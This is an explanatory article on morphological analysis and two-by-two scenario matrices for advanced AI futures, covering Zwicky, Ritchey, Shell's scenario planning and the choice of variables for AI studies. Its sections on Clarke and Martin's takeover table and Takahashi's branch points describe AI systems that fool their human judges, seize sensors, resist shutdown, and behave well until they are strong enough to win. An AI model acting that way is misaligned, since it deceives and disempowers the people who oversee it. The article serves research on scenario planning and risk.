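# Morphological analysis and scenario matrices for advanced AI futures

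## What these methods are and why they are used for AI

Morphological analysis is a method for describing many possible futures. An analyst lists the uncertain features of a problem, gives each feature a few possible states, and examines every combination that is internally consistent. The two-by-two matrix is a simpler, related method with two features and four futures. Engineers, companies and government agencies have used such methods since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, researchers have applied them to advanced AI, meaning systems that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, or that could escape human control.

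### Scenarios and forecasts

These methods produce a set of scenarios. A scenario describes a possible future so that people can prepare for it, without predicting that it will happen. A forecast is a prediction, usually with a date or a probability, such as "There is a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047." People can judge whether a forecaster deserves trust by comparing enough of their forecasts with what happened.

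A scenario writer claims only that the parts of a scenario could occur together and that, if they did, somebody would wish they had prepared. The writer does not claim that this future is more likely than the others in the set, or that the real future will match any of them. This makes a scenario very hard to refute, so readers have to judge the set by whether each future is internally consistent, whether the futures really differ, and whether any of them would change a decision.

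The usual defence of these methods is a comparison with military planning, where planners write plans for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely it is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want governments to treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) the same way. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They add that a minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that probability. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, write that people constantly ask researchers who study global catastrophes what they should worry about most. They trace the question to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew exactly which disaster was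 coming, and they prefer tools that explore a wide range of futures.

The word "scenario" can mislead because people in AI circles also use it for forecasts written as stories, which readers should score as forecasts. In 2021, for example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a single detailed story about the coming years. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, credits him with anticipating chatbots and chain-of-thought (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer). The post also describes a plan to write similar stories and check after a few months what came true.

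### Morphological analysis and its simpler relatives

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed general morphological analysis and promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974. "Morphology" comes from the Greek for shape or form. Biologists study the morphology of organisms and linguists study the morphology of words. Zwicky wanted to study the structure of any problem the same way, including conceptual ones. He applied the method to the classification of astronomical objects, to jet and rocket propulsion, and to the law of space travel, according to *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002).

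The central device is the morphological box, a table of all the variables and their values. A variable is one uncertain feature of the problem, and a value is one of the states it can take. Ritchey's toy example has three variables. Colour has five values (red, green, blue, yellow, brown), texture also has five, and size has three (large, medium, small). Choosing one value for every variable gives a combination, such as red, rough and large. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values:

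5 × 5 × 3 = 75

If the speed of AI progress replaces colour, the number of leading developers replaces texture and the strictness of regulation replaces size, the same box holds 75 outline futures. Adding a fourth variable with four values would raise the total to 300.

Many of these combinations will be nonsense. In a cross-consistency assessment, the analyst judges every pair of values from different variables and discards each combination that contains an incompatible pair. For example, if nothing small in the toy box can be rough, the analyst can discard five combinations, one for each colour, without inspecting them separately, which leaves 70.

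Zwicky had to do such work by hand. In 1995 the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where Tom Ritchey was a research director, developed software to support the method, and Ritchey has since directed more than 100 projects with it. One concerned Sweden's bomb shelters, a costly programme whose purpose had become doubtful after the Cold War. The team put technical, financial, political and ethical questions into the same box. Its ten variables produced more than 500,000 combinations, and even a teaching version with six variables has 2,304. The team judged that giving everybody the same quality of shelter was incompatible with favouring any region over another. With the software, an analyst can fix a value like "same quality for all" and immediately see which options remain for the other variables, so the box can be used to explore what-if questions.

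A morphological box covers every combination of the values somebody wrote down, but it omits any possibility that nobody thought to include as a value, however many combinations it has. It therefore does not achieve Zwicky's ambition, quoted by Ritchey, to derive "all the solutions of any given problem".

The two-by-two matrix is the best-known simpler relative of morphological analysis. A team picks two critical uncertainties, variables it considers both highly important and highly uncertain, gives each two values, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) treats a typology with two dimensions as a small morphological model. The matrix belongs to the wider practice of corporate scenario planning. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) traces that practice to work at RAND in the 1960s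 and describes how it became widespread through the example of the oil company Shell. Four stories are easy to remember and to discuss in a boardroom, but every other variable gets less attention, and each story settles those variables without much argument.

### Transformative AI, AI takeover and takeoff speed

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The phrasing comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 of a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because the definition concerns effects, a collection of systems could qualify even if none of them had a mind much like a person's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared Karnofsky's wording with three others in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and found all four somewhat ambiguous. One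 of them, Allan Dafoe's, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but doesn't specify what counts as radical.

Their remedy is to separate levels of change. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain, war and diplomacy. Electricity spread through nearly every industry. The industrial revolution altered the course of economic growth itself. Nobody could practically reverse any of these changes afterwards. The distinction between levels matters in scenario work because two people who both write "transformative AI arrives" in a box may have changes of very different scale in mind, and they will then disagree about which other values are compatible with it.

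AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity's future against human wishes. It differs from a future in which people use AI to dominate other people. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes both. In one, a ruthless few hold power through robotic armies and propaganda tailored to each individual. In the other, people create super-intelligent systems, fail to align them with humanity's interests, and so set off a relentless optimisation that leaves the planet uninhabitable for humans. Only the second is a takeover, though a takeover need not end in extinction. A study that uses a single value called "catastrophe" mixes the two, which require different precautions.

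Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability, which might take decades or months. It describes change in the AI systems, not directly how fast factories, hospitals or ministries change. Sarma and colleagues list the speed of capability gain and the speed of society's transformation as separate points of dispute. A morphological box can also separate them by giving each its own variable.

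### Why the methods appeal for AI

Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Forecasters have done well on AI where a good measure of progress existed. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 on, extended the line, and correctly arrived at 1997 as the year a program would pass the top human players. Forecasters have no such universally accepted scale for general machine intelligence, let alone for an AI takeover.

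Experts also disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Different wordings of the same question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. Some of this spread comes from definitions, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text; the researchers directed the work and checked the claims and citations.) Averaging these views into one date would hide most of what a planner needs to know,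 so a morphological box can include them as separate values.

The factors also interact. A treaty that would hold if capabilities grew over thirty years might be worthless if they grew over six months, so assessing the treaty requires some view on takeoff speed. Ritchey based his case for the method on problems like this, where many of the factors are political, the actors respond to one another, and no further research will remove the uncertainty. He adds that readers can seldom trace the reasoning of ordinary policy studies from the first question to the conclusion. With a morphological box, a critic can find the exact pair of values that the team ruled out and dispute it.

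Ritchey goes further and calls causal modelling and simulation "relatively useless" for such problems, which is too strong for AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power and the regular gains from larger training runs have predictive value. Statistical methods also looked more promising than scenarios to the specialists whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted, with judgement as a useful supplement. The panel was small (of 32 people invited, 15 answered and 12 rated the research questions and methods), but their view is sensible. When a variable has a measurable trend, a scenario team should use it to decide which values to list.

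Another reason Avin wants more than one or two pictures of the future is that debates can focus entirely on utopian or dystopian extremes. He calls this "the half pipe of doom," a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy. Even in a toy morphological box, most of the 75 cells lie between those extremes.

### How they entered AI research

An early attempt to plan a route to human-level AI used a different technique, the technology roadmap, and went badly. In 2009 thirteen specialists met to agree on a series of milestones. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the participants tended to favour routes that matched their own research. The group ended up with seven test situations, including preschool-level learning and holding ordinary jobs, arranged on a grid of cognitive development. The organisers compared the problem to a mountain with many paths and no obvious easiest one.

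Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed scenario mapping to show the many paths, with each scenario as a point in a network and arrows between points representing causal links. One version, scenario network mapping, involves about 20 people in workshops over several days and typically yields 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight for traditional methods. The arrows show how the world reached a given state, whereas a combination in a morphological box only describes the state. Gruetzemacher's *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) lists the time and the 15 to 20 experts required as the weaknesses of scenario network mapping. It also proposes his own technique, judgmental distillation mapping, which handles 6 to 30 scenarios and assigns them probabilities. The case for these proposals rested on how similar techniques had performed in other fields.

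Avin's survey, which was awaiting publication in 2019, reviewed a wider set of tools, including novels, films, expert surveys, trend lines and scenario workshops. He knew of no participatory workshop or role-play on the long-term future of AI, and he then helped build one. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game tested in more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 players. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, who designed the game, call it promising based on preliminary findings.

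Fuller studies followed between 2022 and 2026, including work by Kyle Kilian and colleagues and by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, as well as the UK government's AI scenarios. RAND's 2026 report recommends combining forecasts with scenario planning, so that forecasts show how the outlook would change under different policies.

### The order of work

A full study runs through six steps, and a mistake at one of them carries into all the later ones.

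1. **Variables.** The team fixes the question, then chooses the uncertain features that bear on it and the values each can take.
2. **Combinations.** It sets the variables side by side in a matrix or a morphological box and counts what they generate.
3. **Consistency.** It removes combinations with incompatible pairs. It may also ask whether the values in a surviving combination would support one another over time, which is the purpose of a method called cross-impact balance.
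4. **Selection.** Hundreds of combinations can survive, and people can work with only a few, so the team picks a small set and writes each one out as a scenario.
5. **Probabilities.** It decides whether to attach likelihoods at all, and if so, to what.
6. **Use.** It tests plans against every scenario in the set, chooses signs to watch for, and revises the set when the evidence changes.

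## Choosing the question, the variables and their values

A scenario study begins with a focal question, which its scenarios should help somebody answer. This question determines which uncertain features of the future belong in the table.

A team that asks "How might AI take over?" wants to understand a mechanism, so it needs variables such as what goals the AI systems pursue, whether one system or many gain power, and how suddenly their abilities grow. If it asks instead "Which policy should we adopt by 2030?", it needs to consider what AI might be able to do by then, who might control it, how many jobs it might displace and whether governments will cooperate. The AI systems' goals then matter only if different goals would call for different policies.

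*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, reviews scenario methods. It uses "x-risk", or existential risk, to cover human extinction, permanent disempowerment and dystopia. One of its examples is a study by Hua and Belfield of how well the European Union could enforce competition law as AI develops. Their variables are the most important input to progress (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of the systems, the number of leading developers, and the types of organisations developing AI and the relationships between them. The most important input matters to a competition regulator because one firm might gain control of it. None of the variables concerns the goals of AI systems, which a study of AI takeover would almost certainly need to include.

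Katzke concludes that no single set of variables is correct, and that one actor may be able to change what another has to treat as fixed. A small company cannot set international safety standards, so they can be a variable in its scenarios. A group of governments could create the standards, and if it builds them into half of its scenarios, the scenarios already contain the decision they are meant to inform. The governments should list the standards among the policies to test and keep as variables the things they do not control, including what other governments do.

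### Tests for a good set

Each variable has to matter to the focal question, and no variable should merely follow from another. The values of each variable have to be mutually exclusive and together cover all the possibilities. Published work on AI includes failures to meet each of these requirements.

Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, asked how AI will shape society and the economy in the coming years. They searched a database of academic papers and used a program to group the results into six topics by vocabulary. Three topics became the variables of their scenarios: digital education, renewable energy and financial markets. Word counts show which subjects researchers write about, but a popular subject may have little effect on the answer. Renewable energy, for instance, could expand or stall for reasons largely unrelated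 to AI. A better test of relevance is to change the variable's value, hold everything else constant, and ask whether the answer to the focal question changes. The arrival date of transformative AI passes this test easily. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* treats it as a variable because it determines which safeguards people have time to put in place.

Redundant variables are harder to spot. Katzke lists the 14 variables that Kyle Kilian and colleagues used in their study of high-level AI. They include the rate at which the technology changes as it becomes more capable and the duration of the transition once a system is capable enough. A fast rate nearly always means a short transition, so a table with both counts much of the same uncertainty twice. To check two variables for redundancy, an analyst can try to write a believable future for each mismatched pair of values,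 such as rapid change with a long transition, which is hard to write. Correlated variables don't need to be merged if the mismatches could happen.

Overlapping values cause a different problem. Katzke sorts existential threats from AI into intentional misuse, structural pressures such as an arms race, accidents, and AI systems that pursue their own goals, and thinks these four probably cover every plausible case. They would still make a bad set of values for one variable, because an arms race could push a company to deploy a system that then escapes its control, and an analyst would have to choose two values. Making the strength of competition a separate variable solves this.

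Values can also leave gaps. The economist Anton Korinek described three futures, which Katzke summarises as business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. These work well as illustrations, but a team that used them as the values of a variable would have nowhere to put AGI in ten years, or in fifty. Values such as "before 2030", "2030 to 2039", "2040 or later" and "never" would cover every case.

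Each variable should also cover only one thing. Hua and Belfield's last variable has six values because it combines the type of developer with whether developers compete or cooperate, and Katzke notes that these are two variables. Hua and Belfield's full set gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, which was too many to examine, so they assessed each variable separately. This hides any effect that depends on two variables together. Katzke illustrates such an effect by combining Korinek's dates with the difficulty of making AI safe. Most people concerned about risk would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five. But if safety turned out to be easy, they might prefer the earlier date, because the benefits would arrive sooner.

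Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for working through combinations by ordinary reasoning at four to six variables. Adding variables also quickly increases the number of relations between them. In the discussion under *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Katzke points out that 14 variables have 91 pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2), and doubts that experts would agree on enough of them. Six variables, the number used in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), have only 15 pairs. Katzke also reviews an approach that keeps 26 variables and draws the influences among them as arrows in a diagram. The diagram shows clearly which variables follow from others, but the result depends on getting a great many arrows right at the start.

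### Ranking by impact and uncertainty

Teams usually think of more variables than they can use, so they rank them by impact and uncertainty. Impact is how much the answer to the focal question would change if the variable took a different value. Uncertainty is how unsure people are about which value it will take. Variables that score high on both are the critical uncertainties, and teams vary them from one scenario to the next. Variables with high impact and low uncertainty normally keep the same value in every scenario. Teams drop variables with little impact.

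Costa and Aparicio's ranking shows how this can go wrong. They gave all six of their topics a high score for impact, so only the uncertainty scores could separate them. They dropped machine learning and predictive analytics, which scored only "medium" for uncertainty. Their four scenarios are an optimistic future, technological stagnation, a focus on sustainability and an economic downturn, and none includes a variable for how capable AI becomes. In the equations they add later, technological advancement follows a preset growth curve whose height depends on the levels of digital education and renewable energy. A school minister who wants to know what to do if AI improves much faster than expected would find no scenario for it.

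If a team fixes a high-impact variable at one value because experts feel sure of it, every scenario contains the experts' guess. If that guess is wrong, every scenario is wrong about something important, and nobody has tested a plan against the alternative.

The experts' confidence can also conceal a disagreement. Imagine ten experts, five of them 90 percent sure that takeoff will last decades and five 90 percent sure that it will last months. Asked to score the uncertainty of takeoff speed, each would call it low. But if the team gives all ten equal weight, the probability of a takeoff lasting decades is

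0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

which is as uncertain as a two-way question can be. The team should therefore measure uncertainty by how far the experts' answers differ, and use their stated confidence only as a supplement. Real groups do split like this. Katzke cites a forecasting tournament in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records debated existential risks for months, and their estimates on AI still failed to converge.

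Official studies from 2026 differ on one such variable, future AI progress. The UK Government lists as a key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) concludes that progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate over the same period. Continued growth may well be more likely than a stall, but a team needs a stall scenario to see which investments or regulations would be wasted if progress stalled. A team that fixes a variable like this should record the value and the evidence for it, and add at least one scenario in which that value is wrong.

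### Variables for AI takeover

The takeover literature began as separate stories, and different writers varied different things. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, took seven prominent stories and looked for the variables that would tell them apart. They settled on three:

- Speed: whether AI capabilities make a sudden jump, far faster than past progress would suggest.
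- Number: whether one AI system takes over or many do.
- Alignment: what undesirable goals the systems pursue, and where those goals came from.

The last variable concerns outer and inner alignment. Developers train an AI system by rewarding it for scoring well on some objective. Outer alignment fails when the objective rewards the wrong thing and the system learns to pursue it. Inner alignment fails when the system ends up with a goal that differs from the training objective. A system trained to reduce reported crime might suppress the reports, which would be an outer failure. It might instead learn to avoid being shut down because staying in operation helped it score well, which would be an inner failure.

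The table sorts the stories by value. It has eight rows because Clarke and Martin describe two versions of "brain-in-a-box", the classic story of a single machine that rapidly becomes superintelligent.

| Scenario | Speed | Number | Alignment failure | What the systems pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box, outer version | Sudden jump | One | Outer | The training objective, such as maximum production |
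| Brain-in-a-box, inner version | Sudden jump | One | Inner | An arbitrary goal that arose during training |
| Flash economy | Sudden jump | Many | Outer | Production and exchange, each system in its own industry |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | Targets such as less reported crime or higher reported satisfaction |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | A world that looks good to human judges |
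| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Maximum output |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | Unrelated goals, such as avoiding shutdown |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Either | Left open |

"Flash economy" and "Soft takeoff" show that the speed of AI progress and the number of systems that end up in charge are separate variables. In "Flash economy", by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth between them. In "Soft takeoff", by Daniel Kokotajlo, AI progresses without a sudden jump, but one system buys more computing power, improves itself faster than its rivals and finally defeats them.

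With two values for each of the three variables, the table has eight possible combinations. The stories cover seven of them, with "Soft takeoff" covering two because it allows either kind of alignment failure. The missing combination is a sudden jump among many systems with inner alignment failures. This looks possible, since several systems could make the same jump and each acquire its own unrelated goal. An analyst who only collected existing stories could easily overlook it.

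Three stories share the combination of gradual progress, many systems and outer failure, so "outer" is too coarse a value. Clarke and Martin separate them by how badly the training objective misses what people want. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", the AI systems work from a rich mixture of human feedback and measurements. The world goes on looking fairly good while people lose control of it, and Clarke and Martin give perhaps even odds that the systems leave some humans alone. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", the systems find it easier to fool their judges and seize the sensors than to improve the world, and eventually they kill or disempower everyone. In "Production Web", the systems never sought human approval, and they use up the water and oxygen that people need. Replacing "outer" with three values for the quality of the objective would separate the stories but raise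 the number of combinations from 8 to 16.

Clarke and Martin expect worse objectives to affect other candidate variables too, by bringing the point of no return forward and causing more warning shots, which are smaller accidents that reveal the problem early. Competition would then have to be stronger to explain why nobody stopped. But a comment supplementing their post describes systems that plan far ahead from the start, expect detection, and behave well until they are strong enough to win. Such systems would give very few warnings despite terrible goals, so the number of warning shots does not follow from alignment alone. A policy team counting on an early accident to alert legislators should therefore keep warning shots as a separate variable.

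Clarke and Martin list further variables, such as how similar the AI systems are and whether they cooperate. Two of these, agency (how far a system can carry out long-term plans) and generality (how broad its abilities are), are high in every story. Clarke and Martin say they would welcome stories about agentic systems with narrow abilities, which hardly anyone had written. Their table covers only part of the danger from AI. In a survey they cite, AI safety and governance researchers assigned about 49 percent of existential catastrophes from AI to the three best-known takeover stories, 26 percent to war and misuse, and 25 percent to other causes. A study of AI catastrophe in general would need variables for what people do with AI as well as what AI systems do.

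In its 2024 research agenda, Convergence Analysis planned a programme of such comparisons. Its staff would collect published scenarios, find the variables on which they differ, combine the values into new scenarios and test strategies against all of them. This is efficient, but comparing published scenarios cannot reveal an assumption that they all share, as the case of agency shows. Variables of this kind also describe how one takeover differs from another without explaining how a takeover happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) addresses that gap by adding step-by-step causal pathways to its list of risk dimensions.

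### Takahashi's branch points

Clarke and Martin assume that machines can become powerful enough to take over. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a paper first published in Japanese in 2018, asks what might prevent it. He identifies six constraints:

1. Autonomy: whether a machine can cope with a wide range of situations without human instructions.
2. Self-improvement: whether it can design a better version of itself.
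3. Energy: how much computation it can extract from a given amount of energy.
4. Physical infrastructure: how quickly it can develop better hardware, since experiments take time.
5. Relative advantage: whether it can predict its rivals well enough to overcome all of them.
6. Locality: how far it can spread out before the speed of light delays its decisions.

The constraints lead to four outcomes. If machines never become autonomous or exceed a sub-human level, the result is the upper-bound scenario. If they become autonomous but hit a limit before any of them can dominate, they form an ecosystem of interdependent agents that people cannot switch off, much as nobody can switch off the internet today. In the multipolar scenario, dominance is technically possible, but treaties or rivalry prevent it. In the singleton scenario, one system overcomes every constraint and gains a decisive strategic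 advantage, which Takahashi defines as having an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

Some of the constraints are weaker than they sound. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. By Takahashi's figures, the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. He estimates that the information lost in a comparable computer operation accounts for roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a thousand times less. Physics therefore permits an affordable machine that computes as much as a brain, though going far beyond human performance on conventional hardware would take a lot of energy.

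The difficulty of gaining a large enough advantage over rivals is a more serious obstacle to a takeover by a single system. The computation needed for many prediction problems grows exponentially with their size, so doubling a machine's computing power might let it predict only slightly further ahead. A small lead over rivals would not be enough to dominate them. Takahashi allows one exception, in which a system gains a temporary lead by luck and uses it to make the lead permanent before the others catch up.

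Takahashi's constraints work as successive forks, so some answers make later questions unnecessary. If machines never become autonomous, for example, nobody needs to ask whether they could out-predict their rivals. A table of six yes-or-no variables would instead contain 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Two of his outcomes, the multipolar and ecosystem scenarios, overlap if they are treated as values of a single variable. He concedes that the multipolar scenario could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, the only difference being that one of them might still gain a decisive advantage. An analyst could instead use one variable for the level of intelligence and another for whether dominance is possible.

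The main omission from Takahashi's six constraints is alignment. They don't cover the machines' goals, apart from a remark that the choice between a multipolar world and a singleton may depend on whether designers can limit the machines' tendency to acquire resources. His scheme would class a singleton that served people well and one that exterminated them as the same outcome. For the question "How might AI take over?", his constraints are best used to decide whether a takeover is feasible, and Clarke and Martin's variables to describe what kind it would be.

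### What 2025 and 2026 changed

The upper-bound scenario has lost the most plausibility. The UK Government reports that the AI systems of 2026 can already work with little supervision and outperform experts in some fields, so a value such as "AI remains below human level and needs constant instruction" no longer describes the present, let alone 2030. A weaker version is still possible, in which AI excels at many tasks but never matches people across the full range of their work.

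Takeoff speed remains very uncertain, since the OECD accepts everything from a stall to an acceleration as possible. In the classic brain-in-a-box scenario, as Clarke and Martin described it in 2021, a single system leaps to superintelligence in a world much like that of the time. A jump now would happen in a world that already uses highly autonomous AI, so a team should keep "sudden jump" as a value but update the description of society that goes with it.

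The form an alignment failure would take, if one occurs, is still unsettled. The UK scenario "Take-Off" combines rapid progress with misaligned systems and a race in which developers neglect safety, so it seems to treat both misalignment and competition as real possibilities. Calendar years are clearer than relative dates. "AGI in about five years" meant roughly 2029 in Katzke's grid of February 2024, but it would mean 2031 if a team copied the phrase in late 2026.

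### The objection about hidden assumptions

A neat table can make weak assumptions look rigorous. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for such assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

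Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparison with humans, often through games and benchmarks, then move to AGI with little explanation and seldom define it well. A considerable number also discuss consciousness or sentience. Probabilities and dates are common, and Bareis and colleagues think these numbers seem more precise than the arguments behind them justify. Most strikingly, almost no paper discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres, politics and the power of large companies. The exceptions include a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and diminishing returns to research would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence.

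Bareis and colleagues hold that the possible futures are too uncertain to be reduced by argument to a manageable number of scenarios, which directly challenges scenario work on AI takeover. If a table's rows assume unlimited chips and steady progress towards superintelligence, adding combinations only produces more futures with the same faulty assumptions.

The review leaves out blogs, books and other work outside the two databases, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. Much of the detailed writing on takeover, including Clarke and Martin's post, is also outside journals. The search predates papers about the systems of 2025 and 2026. And a paper that doesn't mention electricity supply may be badly argued without being wrong about the danger. The review shows that the assumptions need defending, but it doesn't establish its conclusion that the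 futures are mostly "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise.

A written table at least exposes assumptions to dispute, whereas readers might not notice them in a vivid story about a rogue machine. Clarke and Martin state that all their systems are agentic and general, so a critic can reject that value and ask what follows. Takahashi opens with four assumptions, among them that somebody will build any technology that is physically possible and economically worthwhile. A critic can point out that this is hard to reconcile with his multipolar scenario, in which treaties hold the technology back.

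The defence works only for what somebody writes down. Clarke and Martin's table has no row for chips, energy or ownership, and most readers will not notice a missing row. Bareis and colleagues supply questions for examining such futures that are useful here, whatever one thinks of their conclusion. They ask, for example, whether an argument assumes linear or exponential growth, whether it considers infrastructure and regulation, and who benefits from drawing attention to the danger. A team can ask these questions of its own draft, then either add a variable, such as whether chips are abundant or scarce, or record the answer in a list of fixed assumptions beside the table.

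## Building and judging a two-by-two matrix

The two-by-two matrix is the quickest way to turn a team's list of variables into scenarios because it needs only two of them. Shell's planners tried the matrix early and found it disappointing, though companies often associate it with Shell.

### Scenario planning at Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system that projected the company's business six years ahead on the assumption that the future would resemble the present. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that in the same year Shell put a veteran employee, Ted Newland, in a small office and told him to think about the future. Newland took up the scenario methods of the American futurist Herman Kahn. In 1971 Pierre Wack joined him from Shell's French subsidiary and became the group's best-known member.

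Wack had already tried a two-by-two in France. His team crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the French rules on selling oil (unchanged or liberalised). Wack (1985) later wrote in *Scenarios* that "simply combining obvious uncertainties did not help much with decision making". The four futures suggested four simple but conflicting strategies, and managers had no better basis for choosing among them than before. In 1971, Shell's top managers likewise found nothing wrong with a set of four global scenarios but could not use them.

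The planners then looked for what Wack called predetermined elements, meaning consequences of events that have already happened. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the river is certain to rise downstream within days. To find these elements in the oil market, the planners asked what each producing country would want. On Shell's projections, Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so Iran would have good reason to pump less and charge more. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. No country had both large reserves and a large need for the money. It was therefore very unlikely that supply would keep growing as oil companies expected.

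In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios. Three described a supply disruption and different responses to it. The other three assumed that supply would somehow be sufficient, and the planners wrote them largely to show managers how much luck this required. One, the "three miracles" scenario, needed huge discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for money they could not use, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of finding enough oil. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the probability that all of them would succeed would be

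0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or less than 3 percent. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil soared.

### What the record supports

Later accounts made larger claims for Shell's scenarios. The magazine strategy+business credits them with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. Another common claim is that Shell rose from seventh to second place among the oil majors. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats it, but adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause.

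The surviving documents, which Jefferson (2022) reviews by date in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, support a more modest account. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports that a planning paper of January 1971 put the highest conceivable oil price for 1975 at $2.75 a barrel. Two years later, the highest price in any of the scenarios was $6.15. Jefferson says that he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that the actual rise was in line with his expectations, but his own recollection is the only evidence for the guess. Wack's group also got the timing wrong, placing the disruption in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement. In May 1973 the planners did issue a single scenario warning of a threat to the industrialised world, but they described its central assumption as extreme.

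Most of Shell did not act on the warnings. Wack estimated that no more than a third of its critical decision centres were preparing for a disruption. One of the 1971 scenarios, which envisaged much more coal and nuclear power, also contributed to an expensive mistake. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear company. In 1981 it sold its share back after concluding that nobody could build the company's reactor profitably. In the 1980s, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, top management largely ignored the scenarios, and Shell has come close to closing the scenario operation at least three times. However, the introduction to Wack's article says that in 1981 Shell sold its excess oil before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling.

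Shell's planners understood why producers would restrict supply and told managers and governments before it happened. This was a real achievement, but they did not forecast the price or the date, and nobody can say how Shell would have ranked without them. Nearly all the detailed testimony comes from people who worked for Shell, including Wack, Jefferson, Wilkinson and Kupers. Their accounts of the failures deserve more trust than their praise, because they had little reason to invent failures.

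### How the matrix became the common form

Wilkinson and Kupers write that two-by-two matrices were "never core to the Shell practice". They trace the mistaken belief that they were to Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and then promoted the matrix at Global Business Network, a consulting firm. Shell's reputation helped spread whatever people took to be its method. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report estimating that 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

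The matrix probably appeals to people partly because it is quick to build. A workshop can agree on two axes in a day, whereas Wack's analysis needed specialists who knew the finances and politics of every major oil exporter. The matrix is quicker because it leaves out that analysis, which Wack considered decisive.

### The procedure, with an AI example

Suppose that a mid-sized country with no leading AI developer asks how it should prepare for powerful AI systems that it does not control.

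**List the drivers.** The team writes down nine variables and gives each two values:

- takeoff speed (gradual or sudden)
- concentration of AI development (one leader or several level competitors)
- alignment (the systems pursue the goals people intended, or other goals)
- warning shots (common or rare)
- the supply of advanced chips (abundant or scarce)
- international cooperation (strong or weak)
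- access to the best models (open or closed)
- public opinion (favourable or hostile)
- military reliance on AI (heavy or light)

The team ranks the variables by scoring each for impact and uncertainty. Alignment would score very high on both. The team might still choose takeoff speed and concentration as the axes, because these determine how long the government would have to react and whom it would have to deal with.

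Each axis needs a dividing line that two people would apply the same way. The team could call a takeoff sudden if it lasts less than a year, and development concentrated if one developer owns more than half of the computing power used to train the most advanced systems. The team also has to say when to measure concentration, for example when AI reaches roughly human level.

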